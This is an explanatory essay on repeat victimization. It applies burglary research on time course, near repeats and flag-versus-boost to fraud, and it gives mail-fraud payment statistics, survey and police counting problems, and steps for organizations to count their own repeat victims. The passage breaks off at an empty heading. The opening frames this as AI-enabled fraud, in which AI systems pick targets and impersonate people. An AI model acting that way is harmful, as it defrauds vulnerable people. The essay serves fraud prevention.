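# Repeat victimization and what it predicts about AI-enabled fraud

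## What repeat victimization is and how fraud differs from burglary

Repeat victimization is the recurrence of crime against the same person, household or place within a stated period. Criminologists have studied it since the 1970s, when hospital records and surveys of the public showed that a small share of people suffered a large share of crime. Much of what they know comes from research on burglary, especially British work that followed a prevention project on the Kirkholt housing estate in Rochdale in the 1980s. Fraud raises the same practical question as burglary. When a bank, police force, consumer agency or online platform learns that a fraudster has just taken money from someone, it has to judge who is likely to be next. AI-enabled fraud, in which an AI system selects the targets, writes or speaks to them, or impersonates someone, makes this judgment more pressing, because living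 near a victim doesn't help predict whom the system will target.

Research shows fairly clearly that a recent burglary victim runs a much higher risk of being burgled than other people do, that the victim's neighbors run a somewhat higher risk, and that both risks are highest in the first days and weeks after the burglary. How far each of these patterns applies to fraud depends on what causes it.

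The usual definition of repeat victimization, from the Home office (the British interior ministry), is that the same person or place suffers more than one incident over a specified period. Pease (1998) quotes it in *Repeat Victimisation*, a review written for police officers. The count depends on which target and period are chosen. If three tenants of one apartment each lose money once, the apartment is a repeat victim but none of the tenants is. If a burglary in January follows one in December, it looks like a first burglary when counted by calendar year. Tura (2026) follows a recent review in preferring the term "recurrent victimization", and counts more than one victimization within 12 months. A near repeat is a crime against a target close to an earlier one. For burglary, close means close in place and time; for fraud, it has to mean similar in some other way.

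### Victims, crimes and crimes per victim

In *Once Bitten, Twice Bitten*, Farrell and Pease (1993) distinguish three measures that people often confuse. Prevalence is the share of a population that suffers at least one crime in a given period. Concentration is the number of crimes per victim. Incidence is the number of crimes per head of the whole population, which equals prevalence multiplied by concentration.

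Suppose fraudsters take money from 50 of a bank's 1,000 customers in a year, on 80 occasions in all. Prevalence is 5%, concentration is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6, and incidence is 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08, or eight frauds per hundred customers. A second bank of the same size also has 80 frauds, but they all fall on 20 people, who lose money four times each. Incidence is again 0.08, but prevalence is 2% and concentration is 4. A manager who saw only the totals would have no reason to treat the two banks differently, but stopping every fraud after a customer's first would prevent 30 frauds at the first bank and 60 at the second.

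People often confuse the number of crimes with the number of victims. Farrell and Pease recall a leading politician who heard that the 1992 British Crime Survey had put crime in England and Wales at fifteen million incidents a year, and who marveled that fifteen million people had fallen victim. Totals can also hide a program's effect. Pease describes a domestic violence initiative after which more women called the police but each called fewer times, so the number of calls stayed the same. The number of calls to a fraud helpline could also stay the same if it persuaded more victims to come forward and then helped each of them properly.

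The best-known figures on how crime is concentrated among victims come from the British Crime Survey, which interviews a large sample of the public about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. Pease averaged its results from 1982 to 1992. Leaving vehicle crime aside, 84% of respondents reported no property crime, 10% reported one, and 2% reported four or more. That 2% suffered 41% of the property crime. Personal crime, which is mostly violence, was more concentrated, with 1% of respondents suffering 59% of it. Pease also cites an older study of small businesses in parts of Leicester, where 17% of businesses suffered 83% of the fraud and the same share suffered 69% of the burglaries.

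Pease warns readers not to get hung up on these percentages, because they depend on how crimes are counted. Merging property and personal crime into one table makes crime look less concentrated, since the people who suffer the most violence are not always the people who suffer the most theft. For all offenses together, Farrell and Pease print one table for 1982 in which about 3% of respondents suffered 24% of incidents, and another for 1992 in which about 4% suffered 44%. They caution that the 1982 calculation understates repeats, that the 1992 one may overstate them, and that the two should not be read as a trend. Farrell (1995), in *Preventing Repeat Victimization*, found that the most victimized 2 or 3% of respondents to victim surveys commonly reported between a quarter and a third of all incidents. Pease, Ignatans and Batty, in *Whatever happened to repeat victimisation?*, put the share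 of property crime that falls on the most victimized 1% at 37% in 2017, up from 22% in 1994. Over those years the total burden of crime fell, but less for repeat victims than for people who suffered one crime.

The survey's cap on repeat incidents has an especially large effect. For most of the survey's history, its statisticians counted no more than five incidents in any series, meaning a run of similar crimes probably committed by the same people, to keep the estimates stable. When the Office for National Statistics tried the calculation without a limit, a single respondent, with 97 violent incidents and a sampling weight above 6,000, added more than 582,000 incidents to the national estimate. Under the cap, the same person added just over 30,000. The agency then set a separate limit for each type of crime, at the 98th percentile of what victims report, but kept five as the minimum. For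 fraud the 98th percentile was three, so the limit stayed at five. Someone who sends money to the same mail fraudster twenty times in a year is therefore counted as having five incidents, which is acceptable for tracking a national trend but doesn't help find that person.

### When the next burglary comes, and where

Criminologists call the way risk changes after a crime its time course. The clearest early measurement came from four years of police records of burglary in Saskatoon, Canada. Farrell and Pease report that the likelihood of a repeat was more than twelve times the expected rate within one month, but less than twice the expected rate at six months. Half of the repeats within the first month came within seven days. The pattern was similar at 33 schools on Merseyside, where 208 of 263 repeat property crimes in 1990 came less than a month after an earlier crime.

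Past victims can face a much higher risk than other people while their absolute risk remains modest. Pease gives the example of an area of 10,000 homes in which burglars strike 100 homes in a year and return to ten of them. Protecting 100 homes at random would prevent about one burglary, while protecting the 100 burgled homes could prevent ten. Even so, 90 of those 100 homes would not have been burgled again without protection. The same calculation applies to any scheme that protects past victims of fraud, though the numbers will differ.

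The Saskatoon curve also had a small hump about four months after the first burglary. Farrell and Pease were inclined to attribute it to burglars who had waited for the insurer to replace the stolen goods. They also suggested that householders unhappy with the insurer's response to a real claim might have made up a second one.

Burglary risk also spreads to neighbors. In *Space-Time Patterns of Risk*, Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues tested this in ten areas, two each in Britain, the Netherlands, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, using a method epidemiologists use to look for contagion. From police records, they paired every burglary in an area with every other one and counted the pairs that were close in both distance and date. Then they shuffled the dates among the locations 999 times and counted again, to see how many close pairs chance would produce. Because the shuffling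 keeps the real places and dates, a high-burglary neighborhood or a busy month can't create the result. They left out repeat burglaries of the same home.

In the Wirral, in northwest England, the records held 366 pairs of burglaries within 100 meters and 14 days of each other, compared with a typical 296 after shuffling. None of the 999 shuffles reached 366. All ten areas had such an excess, and in each, homes within 200 meters of a burgled home were at raised risk for at least two weeks. The effect reached farther in Australia and the Netherlands than in the United States, and it lasted longer than two weeks in Canberra, The Hague and Philadelphia. The 24% excess in the Wirral is much smaller than the twelvefold rise for the burgled home itself. A count of pairs and a rate per home are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a defender with little money should protect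 the victim first and then the neighbors.

Johnson and colleagues write of the "communication" of risk between nearby homes, but they don't mean literal contagion. They think the same burglar hits several nearby homes in quick succession. The type of housing also seems to matter. *Infectious Burglaries*, an earlier study of 34 months of police records from Brisbane, found near repeats mainly in suburbs where the houses were alike. When houses are nearly identical, what a burglar learned in the first one applies next door, so there is less reason to return to the same house than there is where houses vary.

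### Flag and boost

Pease sorts the reasons for repeats into flag and boost. In the flag explanation, the first crime reveals a lasting risk that was already there. For example, a handsome house with no visible security on the edge of a poor area attracted burglars last year and will attract them next year. In the boost explanation, the first crime itself raises the chance of the next, for example because the burglar could not carry everything away. Academic papers call these risk heterogeneity and event dependence (or state dependence).

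He illustrates the difference with a sports team that loses its first two matches. On a flag account, it lost the second match because it had been a poor team all along. On a boost account, the first defeat destroyed its confidence and it played timidly in the second. The results are the same, but the coach would need to find new players in the first case and rebuild the team's confidence in the second. With fraud, a flag account would call for lasting help to the person at risk, such as a standing limit on large transfers. A boost account would call for fast help that can also be temporary, such as a new phone number and a few weeks of closer checks on payments.

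Burglars describe boosts in several sets of interviews that Pease gathers. In one, with 21 convicted multiple burglars in an English prison, 76% said they had gone back to a number of houses, burgling them between two and five times. Their reasons were the low risk, the familiar layout, the easy access, and the goods they had left behind or the owners had since replaced. Pease and colleagues quote a Glasgow burglar who gave his reason as "big house, small van." An armed robber in another study said, "It was so easy I went back ten days later." In West Yorkshire, 86 of 186 people with burglary convictions admitted repeating some crime against the same target.

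Pease uses a passage from earlier work to explain the burglar's thinking. On a first walk down a street, a burglar sees houses that look suitable and houses that look unsuitable. After one successful burglary, there is also a house the burglar knows to be suitable, and it takes the least effort to burgle. Burglars can also pass this knowledge on. In one of the interview studies, almost half of the burglars said they had gone to a house because other offenders told them about burgling it.

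These accounts are limited because they come from burglars who got caught, and a burglar cannot say how many other people have robbed the same house. Police records help a little. In early work on West Yorkshire cases where officers had solved more than one burglary of the same target, the same person was responsible in about 80%. Pease concludes that boosts are probably the main cause of repeats. It is harder to say how well statistical methods can separate boosts from flags, and the evidence on this for fraud is largely separate.

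Flag and boost can also act on the same person. *Victim Careers and "Career Victims"*, by Farrell, Tseloni and colleagues, gives the example of someone abused in several relationships. Within each relationship, one attack makes the next more likely because the abuser learns that nothing happens in response. Being abused in several relationships suggests some lasting risk. Romance fraud could work in the same way. Each payment could encourage the same fraudster to demand more, while loneliness or a recent bereavement could leave the person vulnerable to a different fraudster the next year.

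### What changes when the crime is fraud

In many frauds, unlike burglaries, the victim takes part by reading the message, believing it, replying and sending the money. The fraudster therefore learns that a particular person answers and pays, whereas a burglar learns about a building. The owner of a burgled house can fit a better lock the same afternoon, but there is no equivalent protection for a person who still believes the story. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2024) report in *Using scammers' data* that 62% of victims in the records of four American mail-fraud operations responded to more than one solicitation. Saying that victims take part does not mean blaming them, and Pease insists that help should never depend on the victim's agreeing to change.

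Not every fraud works this way. According to the Office for National Statistics, offender and victim had no contact in 79% of fraud incidents in the year to March 2025. The figure was 90% for bank and credit account fraud, which includes the misuse of card details. These crimes are closer to burglary, and replacing the card or closing the account removes most of what the criminal gained. A bank that groups them with frauds in which the customer made the payment will average two very different risks.

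Distance, which gives burglary its near repeats, hardly matters in fraud. Most burglars offend close to home, in areas they already know. In frauds that involved contact, the first approach came by telephone in 39% of incidents, online in 32%, by email in 13%, by text message in 4% and face to face in only 9%. Reaching a target on another continent takes a caller about as much effort as reaching one in the next street. The steep time course of repeats does not seem to depend on distance, though. Pease and colleagues mention a study of attacks on computer networks in which repeats also came quickly. The burglary findings on timing may therefore apply to fraud more readily than those on location.

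Fraud also differs from burglary in its target. A burglar has to return to a house, which stays where it is and which only one crew can empty at a time. A fraudster's target is a phone number, email address or login, together with the knowledge that its owner once paid. Anyone who has this information can copy it, sell it or keep it for years. Fraudsters can pass on a victim list, a written record of people who have paid, whereas burglars pass on tips by word of mouth.

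Some of this information stays useful to criminals longer than the rest. Farrell and Pease observe that a thief who wants to profit from a stolen card must use it as often as possible for a day or two and then destroy it, so the risk from the card soon ends. A name on a victim list may stay useful long after that. If so, the risk of repeat fraud should be brief for stolen credentials and last much longer for people who have paid. This is an inference from how the crimes work, and dated records of repeat payments could refute it. Fraud may also have an equivalent of the burglar who waits for the insurance money. Victims got all their money back in 85% of the bank and credit account frauds that caused a loss, which leaves an account worth attacking again if the criminal still has a way in. This is a reason to close the way in before reimbursing victims, not a reason to deny them reimbursement.

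Lastly, the victim may not know that a crime took place. Burglary victims will usually notice a forced door, but someone who gave money to a fake charity may never find out. Pease lists unawareness, with fraud as an example, among the reasons why victims fail to change the circumstances that led to the first crime. Unawareness also makes repeats harder to count. Farrell and Pease calculate that if each burglary has a 70% chance of reaching police records, only 49% of households burgled twice will appear there twice (0.7 × 0.7), while 42% will appear once and 9% won't appear at all. They note that this overstates the undercount, because people who report one burglary are more likely to report the next. If a fraud had, purely for illustration, a 10% chance of reaching the records, only one two-time victim in a hundred would appear as a repeat. The risk of another burglary is highest right after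 a crime that somebody has noticed, but the period of highest risk for fraud may pass before anyone knows there is a victim to protect.

### Nearness without geography

In 1998, Pease proposed thinking of repeats as one end of a scale of similarity, an idea that suits fraud better than the crimes he had in mind. A second burglary of the same house is a full repeat because the target is identical. If a mugger attacks one identical twin on Monday and the other on Tuesday, believing them to be the same person, the second attack is what Pease calls a virtual repeat. A burglar in the West Yorkshire interviews gave a real example. All the new gas stations of one large chain had the same floor plan, so breaking into one taught him how to break into the others, wherever they were.

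Four kinds of similarity between victims seem worth testing for fraud. The most obvious is living in the same household. People who live together share an address, often a landline and sometimes a bank account, so a letter or call that reached one of them can easily reach another. Banks already hold the data to test this, but they would need to clean it first. Farrell and Pease warn that police dispatchers do not always enter an address the same way, and give a made-up example in which a computer would treat six versions of one address as six separate places.

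Fraud risk can also spread through a victim's social circle. In 26% of hacking incidents in the English and Welsh survey, the offender got in through the victim's social media account or messaging app. Whoever controls such an account can write to the victim's friends under a name they trust, so the victim's contacts are at raised risk, wherever they live. The platform can see who those contacts are, but the victim's bank mostly cannot.

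People whose records are in the same leaked database are the fraud equivalent of neighbors, even if they have nothing else in common. Offenders reached personal information through a company's or organization's customer records in 28% of hacking incidents. A first fraud against one customer in a stolen file is a sign that someone has begun to use it. The breached company has the list of people to warn, but the banks see the frauds, so neither can connect the two alone.

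Johnson and colleagues' shuffling test would work for each of these links with little change. The analyst would record whether two victims share a household, appear in each other's contacts, or were customers of the same breached company, instead of the distance between them in meters. The analyst would then test whether linked victims suffer frauds within two weeks of each other more often than they do when the dates are shuffled.

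A shared profile is the hardest likeness to identify, because it depends on which features the fraudster cares about. These might be age, a recent bereavement, a search for work, or having answered a certain kind of advertisement. Advertisers use look-alike targeting, which takes data on known responders and finds other people who resemble them. A fraudster with a list of past payers has the data to do the same. The resulting victims would be near repeats in the same sense as the gas stations, because they are different people in different places who are open to the same approach. To find these people before the fraudster does, a defender has to learn from past victims which features the fraudster is matching on, and street address is unlikely to be one of them.

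## Counting repeat fraud victims

Defenders who want to learn from past victims first have to find them and count how often each has lost money. Estimates of the share of fraud victims who suffer more than one fraud run from about 4%, in police reports from Wales, to 62%, in the files of American mail fraudsters. Surveys of the public fall in between. The frauds differ, but much of the gap comes from differences in counting methods. The fraudsters' files are the best place to start because the fraudsters had a commercial reason to record every payment.

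### The fraudsters' customer files

The files belonged to four enterprises that the US Postal Inspection Service, the federal police agency for mail crime, investigated and stopped. Two sold psychic readings by letter under the names Maria Duval and Maria Rochefort. The other two, Fennel-Kern and Data Matrix Inc. (DMI), told people that they had won a sweepstakes or lottery and had to pay a fee to collect. All four kept customer databases like those of ordinary businesses, with names, addresses, and the date and amount of each payment. For *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention Study*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) merged the files and found 1,383,755 victims in the United States. These people made 11,870,085 payments, worth $347 million, between 1999 and 2018.

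The hard part was deciding which records belonged to the same person. First names and surnames sometimes appeared in the wrong order, and misspellings were common. The researchers sorted each person's names alphabetically and used an 11-digit ZIP code, which identifies a single delivery point, to give each address one standard form. They then trained a matching program by labeling, for each database, at least 100 pairs of records as the same person and at least 100 as different people. The program classified the remaining pairs by name, address and, where available, date of birth. They ran it within each database and then across all four. Without matching across databases, the total would be 1,726,755 victims, about 25% too many, and the average number of payments per victim would be 6.9 instead of 8.6.

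A false match merges two people into a repeat victim who doesn't exist, and a missed match hides a repeat by splitting one person in two. The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that 0.4% of the victims in the merged file were more than one person. To estimate missed matches, they looked at 50 delivery points with more than one listed victim and 50 birthdays that several victims shared, and concluded that the program had missed at least 2.9% of matches. The true rate is probably higher, because neither check finds a person whose records differ in both address and date of birth. Someone who moved house may therefore appear as two people. But the researchers also accepted matches between people with the same address and surname, so a married couple who each paid once can appear as one person who paid twice.

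Incomplete records were a bigger problem than faulty matching. DMI's file held 9.5 million US transactions, but the researchers could attach a name and address to only 6.7 million. They left out the other 2.8 million, worth $49.3 million, so some people who seem to have paid DMI once almost certainly paid it more often. The files also cover only four enterprises, and a person who paid one of them once may have paid others whose records nobody seized. The counts of repeat victims are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

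### The chance of paying again

About 38% of the victims paid once, 15% twice, 9% three times, 6% four times and 15% between five and ten times. The 9% who paid more than 20 times, whom Langton and colleagues call chronic victims, averaged 59 payments each.

These shares show how likely victims were to pay again after each payment. The chance is the share who made the next payment divided by the share who had got that far. Everyone in the file paid at least once and 62% paid at least twice, so the chance of a second payment was 62%. Since 47% paid at least three times, the chance of a third payment for someone who had made two was 47 ÷ 62, or 76%.

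| Payments so far | Share of victims who made at least this many | Share who made at least one more | Chance of paying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 47% | 76% |
| 3 | 47% | 38% | 81% |
| 4 | 38% | 32% | 84% |

The published shares are rounded, so each result could be off by a point or two. After the fourth payment, the shares are grouped into bands, so only an average can be calculated. The chance of paying again averaged about 90% per step between the fifth and eleventh payments, and about 94% between the eleventh and twenty-first. If it had stayed at 62% throughout, only about 100 of the 1.38 million victims would have reached a twenty-first payment, but about 122,000 did. The rise doesn't prove that paying once makes a person more willing to pay again, because people who were always willing to pay make up more of the group with each payment.

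These percentages have no time limit. The 62% is the chance of paying again at any time before the enterprises closed, a period of more than ten years for some victims. A bank estimating what share of this month's victims will lose money again within a year should expect a lower figure.

A later set of records looks even more extreme. From July 2021 to January 2023, the Postal Inspection Service intercepted envelopes on their way to suspected mail fraudsters, and 16,903 of them had a complete return address. These came from only 2,857 addresses, an average of almost six envelopes each, and 2,000 of those addresses also appear in the databases seized earlier. But intercepted mail overstates the share of victims who pay often, because someone who sends 20 envelopes is much more likely to turn up in it than someone who sends one. Counting payments in the seized databases has the same effect,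 since chronic victims are 9% of the people but made about 60% of the payments. A bank that studies a random sample of fraudulent payments will therefore overrepresent repeat victims, so it should sample customers instead.

### Losses, intervals and age

Chronic victims lost an average of $1,771 each and supplied 62% of the four enterprises' revenue, while people who paid once lost an average of $22 and supplied 3%. Nobody can recognize chronic victims until they have already paid many times, so a program that protected only them would miss their earlier payments. A program that stopped every further payment after a victim's first would have prevented 88% of all the payments in the files, but it would have had to protect all 1.38 million people. Starting after the fourth payment would have prevented about 71% of payments while protecting 38% of the people, and starting after the twentieth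 would have prevented about 40% while protecting about 9%. These figures are upper limits, because no real program stops every payment.

Payments stayed small. Sweepstakes victims sent an average of $24 the first time and $22 the second, and the average was $25 after the twentieth payment. Psychic victims' average payment rose from $20 to $32 at the second payment, then slowly to $37. A bank that looked for large or growing transfers would have missed nearly all of this, although banks handled much of the money. In DMI's records, 54% of payments were checks, 10% were credit card payments, and 21% had no recorded method. A series of small checks to the same kind of payee would have been a better warning sign than the size of any one check.

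The average gap between payments also shrank, from 201 days between the first and second payments to 20 days once a victim had paid more than 20 times. The later averages include only the most frequent payers, so they do not show that individual victims sped up. The average gap was 36 days for sweepstakes and 94 days for psychic readings, and Langton and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect how often each enterprise sent out letters. A few gaps of several years would raise the 201-day mean, so many second payments probably came much sooner.

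Most victims (81%) appear in only one of the four databases, and they paid four times on average. Another 15% appear in two and 3% in three. The 1% who appear in all four paid 85 times on average. This overlap affects counting because the people who pay most often are also the most likely to be paying several fraudsters at once. An organization that sees payments to only one fraudster will therefore undercount payments most for the worst-affected victims.

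Only the psychic enterprises asked for dates of birth, so these are available for 960,295 victims. People in their 80s were about 15% of this group but made 27% of the payments and suffered 30% of the losses, even though they had fewer years left to pay. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), a journal article on the same files, reports that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s, and that victims aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 60s and 70s had higher odds of falling for more than one enterprise, and those over 80 had lower odds.

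The age differences are modest compared with the effect of payment history. The chance of paying again rose by more than a third between the first payment and the fourth. Part of the age effect may also reflect how many letters people received. The National Institute of Justice (2025), which funded the research, points out in *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* that the files contain payments but not the letters people ignored. If older people received more letters, they would have paid more often even if they were no easier to persuade. A defender who has both a customer's age and payment history should give the history much more weight.

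### What surveys of the public miss

Results from the Crime Survey for England and Wales are very different. In *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that 3.8 million people suffered 4.5 million frauds in the year to March 2026, or about 1.2 each. The share who suffer more than one in a year depends on the year and the definition. *There were almost 6m cases of fraud and computer misuse* (2016), in the trade magazine PCR, reports ONS figures showing that 16% of fraud victims had been victims more than once. Enterprise Times (2018) reported 19%, but for fraud and computer misuse together, so a person who suffered one of each would count. Correia's *Patterns of online repeat victimisation and implications for crime prevention* cites an ONS figure of 12% for fraud alone in the year to March 2020. The newest ONS fraud tables, published on 22 October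 2026, cover the year to March 2026 and break the results down by type of offense and victims' characteristics.

Part of the difference from the mail-fraud files is real. Bank and credit account fraud, which often ends when the card is replaced, made up 2.8 million of the 4.5 million incidents. The rest comes from the survey's design, because interviewers ask only about the previous 12 months and repeats can take longer than that. Suppose someone makes two payments to fraudsters 201 days apart, the average gap in the mail-fraud files. Only 29% of the 12-month periods that include at least one of the payments include both, which is (365 − 201) ÷ (365 + 201). In the other 71%, this person would appear to be a one-time victim.

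The cap on repeat incidents, which the ONS now sets by type of crime and keeps at five for fraud, removes more. Capping each person's total in the mail-fraud files at five would remove two-thirds of the payments and lower the average from 8.6 per person to 2.8. The actual cap applies to runs of similar crimes within a single year, so it would remove fewer payments, but all of them would come from the people who paid most often. The survey also leaves out people in care homes, although mail-fraud losses were largest among people in their 80s.

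Some victims don't tell interviewers about a fraud because they don't know it happened or don't want to discuss it. When AARP, the American association for older people, surveyed known fraud victims in 2003, half of the lottery fraud victims did not mention their payments when asked, and neither did 77% of the investment fraud victims. Langton and colleagues also cite research in which victims aged 55 or over were less likely than younger ones to acknowledge a fraud. If repeat victims are especially reluctant to acknowledge fraud, which nobody seems to have measured, surveys will undercount them more than other victims.

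Even the number of victims is hard to establish from American surveys. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2017 Supplemental Fraud Survey covered about 51,000 people and seven types of fraud, and found that 1.25%, or about 640 people, had been victims in the previous year. If 12% of them were repeat victims, as in England and Wales, researchers would have fewer than 80 to study, too few to compare one type of fraud with another. A Federal Trade Commission survey cited by Langton and colleagues found that up to 16% of American adults fall for mass-marketing frauds each year. The surveys define fraud and ask about it differently, but a gap of more than tenfold is reason to be cautious about using either to estimate repeat victimization.

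The definition of a repeat victim matters too, even with the same interviews. In *Measuring recurrent victimization*, Tura, Buil-Gil and Adeniyi (2026) used the answers of 32,410 people in the 2019/20 Crime Survey to count incidents across five types of crime, then applied several cutoffs from earlier research. One definition starts at two incidents, another at three (one more than the average victim), and another at four (the top 10%). The top-10% definition led to biased conclusions about who becomes a repeat victim, while the two-or-more definition and a plain count did better. Organizations should therefore store the count itself and apply a cutoff only when they need one.

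### What police reports miss

Correia studied reports that individuals in Wales made to Action Fraud, then the national reporting center, from October 2014 to September 2016. Of the 10,001 reports she could use, 787 came from 350 people who had reported more than once, so about 4% of victims made 8% of the reports. She linked reports by exact and approximate matching of personal details, then checked 100 pairs by hand and found no errors. Because she had set the method to avoid false matches, it may have missed some true ones. She excluded North Wales, one of the four Welsh police forces, because so many personal details were missing that they distorted the matching.

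The number is so low mainly because few victims report. According to Correia, victims reported only about 8% of frauds to the police. At that rate, by Farrell and Pease's calculation for burglary, someone defrauded twice would appear in the records twice only 0.64% of the time. Small losses are the least likely to be reported. Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, compared the victims in nine American fraud cases with the complaints about the same frauds. Where the average loss was between $40 and $90, as few as one victim in 2,500 complained, compared with nearly one in ten where losses were much larger. At the lower rate, the 526,000 people who paid the mail fraudsters once would have made about 210 complaints.

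The rules for recording crime also hide more repeats in fraud than in computer misuse. If a victim reports several payments to the same fraudster together, the police record one crime. If someone breaks into three of a person's online accounts, the police record three crimes. Correia found that 6% of computer misuse victims made 15% of computer misuse reports, compared with 3% and 7% for fraud, and she warns that the recording rules may explain the difference. A police force that used these figures to set its priorities could give more attention to hacking victims than to romance fraud victims who had paid twenty times.

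The two-year window also makes repeat victims harder to count, because a person's earlier or later reports may fall outside it. Changes in the reporting system cause problems too. Halfway through the period, the company that ran Action Fraud's call center went into administration, and the number of reports dropped sharply. In December 2025, the City of London Police replaced Action Fraud with a new service, Report Fraud, and the supply of recorded fraud data to the ONS is suspended during the change. The ONS expects the new system to affect future figures. Some reports from the fraud-prevention body Cifas now count as crimes when they did not before, so an apparent jump in repeat victims after December 2025 may only reflect the new rules.

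Unlike the survey, the Welsh reports include dates. Half of the repeat reports came within 12 days of the previous one, although 122 came on the same day. Without the same-day reports, the median gap was 40 days. Correia concludes that help should ideally reach victims within two weeks to a month. However, the gaps between the crimes could be much longer than the gaps between reports, because a victim who discovers two old frauds in the same week will report them close together. Help soon after a report is still sensible, because that is when an organization first knows whom to help, but the data don't show that the danger has passed after a month.

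About two-thirds of the time, the next report was of the same broad type as the one before, so advice about the fraud a victim has just suffered is a reasonable start, but it shouldn't be the only advice. Repeat victims were somewhat older, with a median age of 57 against 50 for people who reported once. Friends or relatives made only 6% of the repeat reports, against 11% of the others, although police staff had expected many repeat victims to have someone report for them. Looking for victims whose families report for them would therefore miss most repeat victims.

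| Source | What it counts | Share of victims with more than one | Average per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized mail-fraud databases, 1999–2018 | Payments, over up to 20 years | 62% | 8.6 |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | Incidents within 12 months | 12% (year to March 2020) | 1.2 (year to March 2026) |
| Welsh police reports, 2014–2016 | Recorded crimes, over two years | 4% | 1.05 |

Correia also cites two studies by the psychologist Monica Whitty with rates between these figures. In a representative survey of the British public, 26% of fraud victims had been victims more than once in their lives. In a study comparing victims with non-victims, 45% of the victims had.

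### From mail fraud to online fraud

The mail-fraud files are the most detailed evidence on repeat payments, but they cover an old-fashioned kind of fraud and an unusual group of people. Langton and colleagues surveyed victims whose addresses appeared both in the seized databases and in mail that the Postal Inspection Service later intercepted. Only 32% of respondents said they often used the internet, and 7% said they often shopped online. Victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud or online romance fraud are mostly different people, so the findings on age should not be applied to them.

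The payments also differ. A mail-fraud victim usually answered a new letter each time and sent about $25, which most people can afford to lose many times. A romance-fraud victim often pays the same person repeatedly, and Correia notes that the requests often escalate as trust grows. In investment fraud, one transfer can take a person's savings. According to the ONS, 11% of the fraud incidents that caused a loss in the year to March 2025 cost the victim £1,000 or more, and 1% cost £10,000 or more. A few very large payments could therefore account for most of the money, so the finding that chronic victims supply 62% of revenue may not hold. The long gaps between payments will probably shrink too, because a fraudster on a messaging app can ask for more the same day.

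The rising chance of paying again is more likely to carry over from mail fraud to online fraud, because it would appear in any fraud where some people are more willing to pay than others, unless victims run out of money. The forecast is that in online romance and investment fraud, the chance of another payment will rise over at least the first few payments, as it did by mail, but the payments will be larger and closer together. Banks could test this with dated records of transfers that customers later reported as fraud. The forecast would be wrong if the chance of another payment fell after the second, or if the amounts and gaps between payments looked like those in the mail-fraud files.

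The mail-fraud files also don't show how many of the same people lose money to other types of fraud. Among the victims who replied to the survey, 71% of those with the longest history of mail fraud had also experienced another type, compared with 53% of those known to have paid once. The second group had only about 50 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But even in that group, more than half had experienced another type of fraud, which suggests that a count limited to one type will miss many repeat victims.

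### Counting repeats in an organization's own data

A bank, platform or police force can avoid most of these errors with records it already has.

1. Decide whether a victim is a person, an account or a household, and keep the choice fixed. Count payments, fraudsters and reports separately, so that twenty payments to one romance fraudster do not become a single case. Store the date of each crime as well as the date of the report.

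2. Link the records before counting anything. Standardize names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, then check samples by hand for both false and missed matches. Report the two error rates with the results, and look at whether particular branches or regions have too many missing details to be included.

3. Give every victim the same amount of time. Take customers whose first known fraud happened at least 12 months ago, check that they had none in the year before it, and follow each for exactly 12 months afterwards. Someone defrauded last week has not yet had time to become a repeat victim, and including that person makes the repeat rate look too low.

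4. Keep the full count for each person, without a cap. Calculate the chance of another payment after the first, second, third and fourth, as in the table of mail-fraud payments above. Report the median gap between payments rather than just the mean, and show same-day repeats separately.

5. Separate frauds in which the customer made the payment from those in which a criminal used the customer's details, and calculate a repeat rate for each.

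6. Compare victims with customers who had no fraud. The seized databases do not allow this, because they contain only people who paid. Suppose 60 of 400 recent victims lose money again within a year, which is 15%, while 1% of other customers lose money for the first time. Past victims then run 15 times the risk, and a bank can judge whether that is enough to justify extra checks on all 400.

7. Estimate what is missing. Ask a sample of known victims about frauds elsewhere, and, where the law allows, compare records with another bank or a phone company. If many victims turn out to have lost money through other channels, the organization should treat its repeat rate as a minimum.

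## Telling whether a first fraud raised the risk or revealed it

Suppose a bank counts its repeat victims carefully and finds that recent victims run fifteen times the risk of other customers. The bank then knows whom to watch, but not whether the first fraud made the second more likely (the boost explanation) or revealed a risk that was already there (the flag explanation). Pease calls this distinction academic for deciding who gets police attention, because an officer who visits victims soon after a crime reaches the right people on either explanation. The distinction matters once the officer has to decide what to do for them.

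Whether a first fraud raised a person's risk or only revealed it affects how much harm to attribute to that fraud. If the fraud only revealed a lasting risk, preventing it would have saved the money involved but left the person as exposed as before. If it raised the risk, preventing it would also have prevented some of the later frauds.

### A high repeat rate with no boost

In a hypothetical bank with 10,000 customers, 9,000 have a 1% chance of losing money to fraud each year and the other 1,000 have a 30% chance. Being defrauded doesn't change a customer's chance. In the first year, fraudsters take money from 90 low-risk and 300 high-risk customers, or 390 in total. In the second year, 90 of the 300 high-risk victims lose money again, and so does about one of the 90 low-risk victims. First-year victims therefore have a 23% risk in the second year, compared with 3.1% for customers who had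 no fraud in the first.

No fraud at this bank caused another. Customers defrauded in the first year run more than seven times the risk of other customers only because more than three-quarters of them belong to the high-risk group, which is a tenth of all customers.

At a second bank, all the customers are alike. Each has a 3.1% risk of fraud each year, except in the year after a fraud, when the risk is 23%. This bank's overall fraud rate also settles at 3.9% a year. Its records would look exactly like the first bank's for two years and differ only in the third.

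| Customer's record so far | Third-year risk, flag only | Third-year risk, boost only |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in both years | 30% | 23% |
| Fraud in the second year only | 21% | 23% |
| Fraud in the first year only | 21% | 3% |
| No fraud | 3% | 3% |

Customers who lost money in the first year but not in the second are still at high risk at the flag bank, while at the boost bank their risk is back to normal. A real bank with three years of records could make this comparison in an afternoon. Preventing all 390 frauds in one year would also leave the boost bank with about 79 fewer frauds the next year, but the flag bank would have no fewer.

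### What the time course can settle

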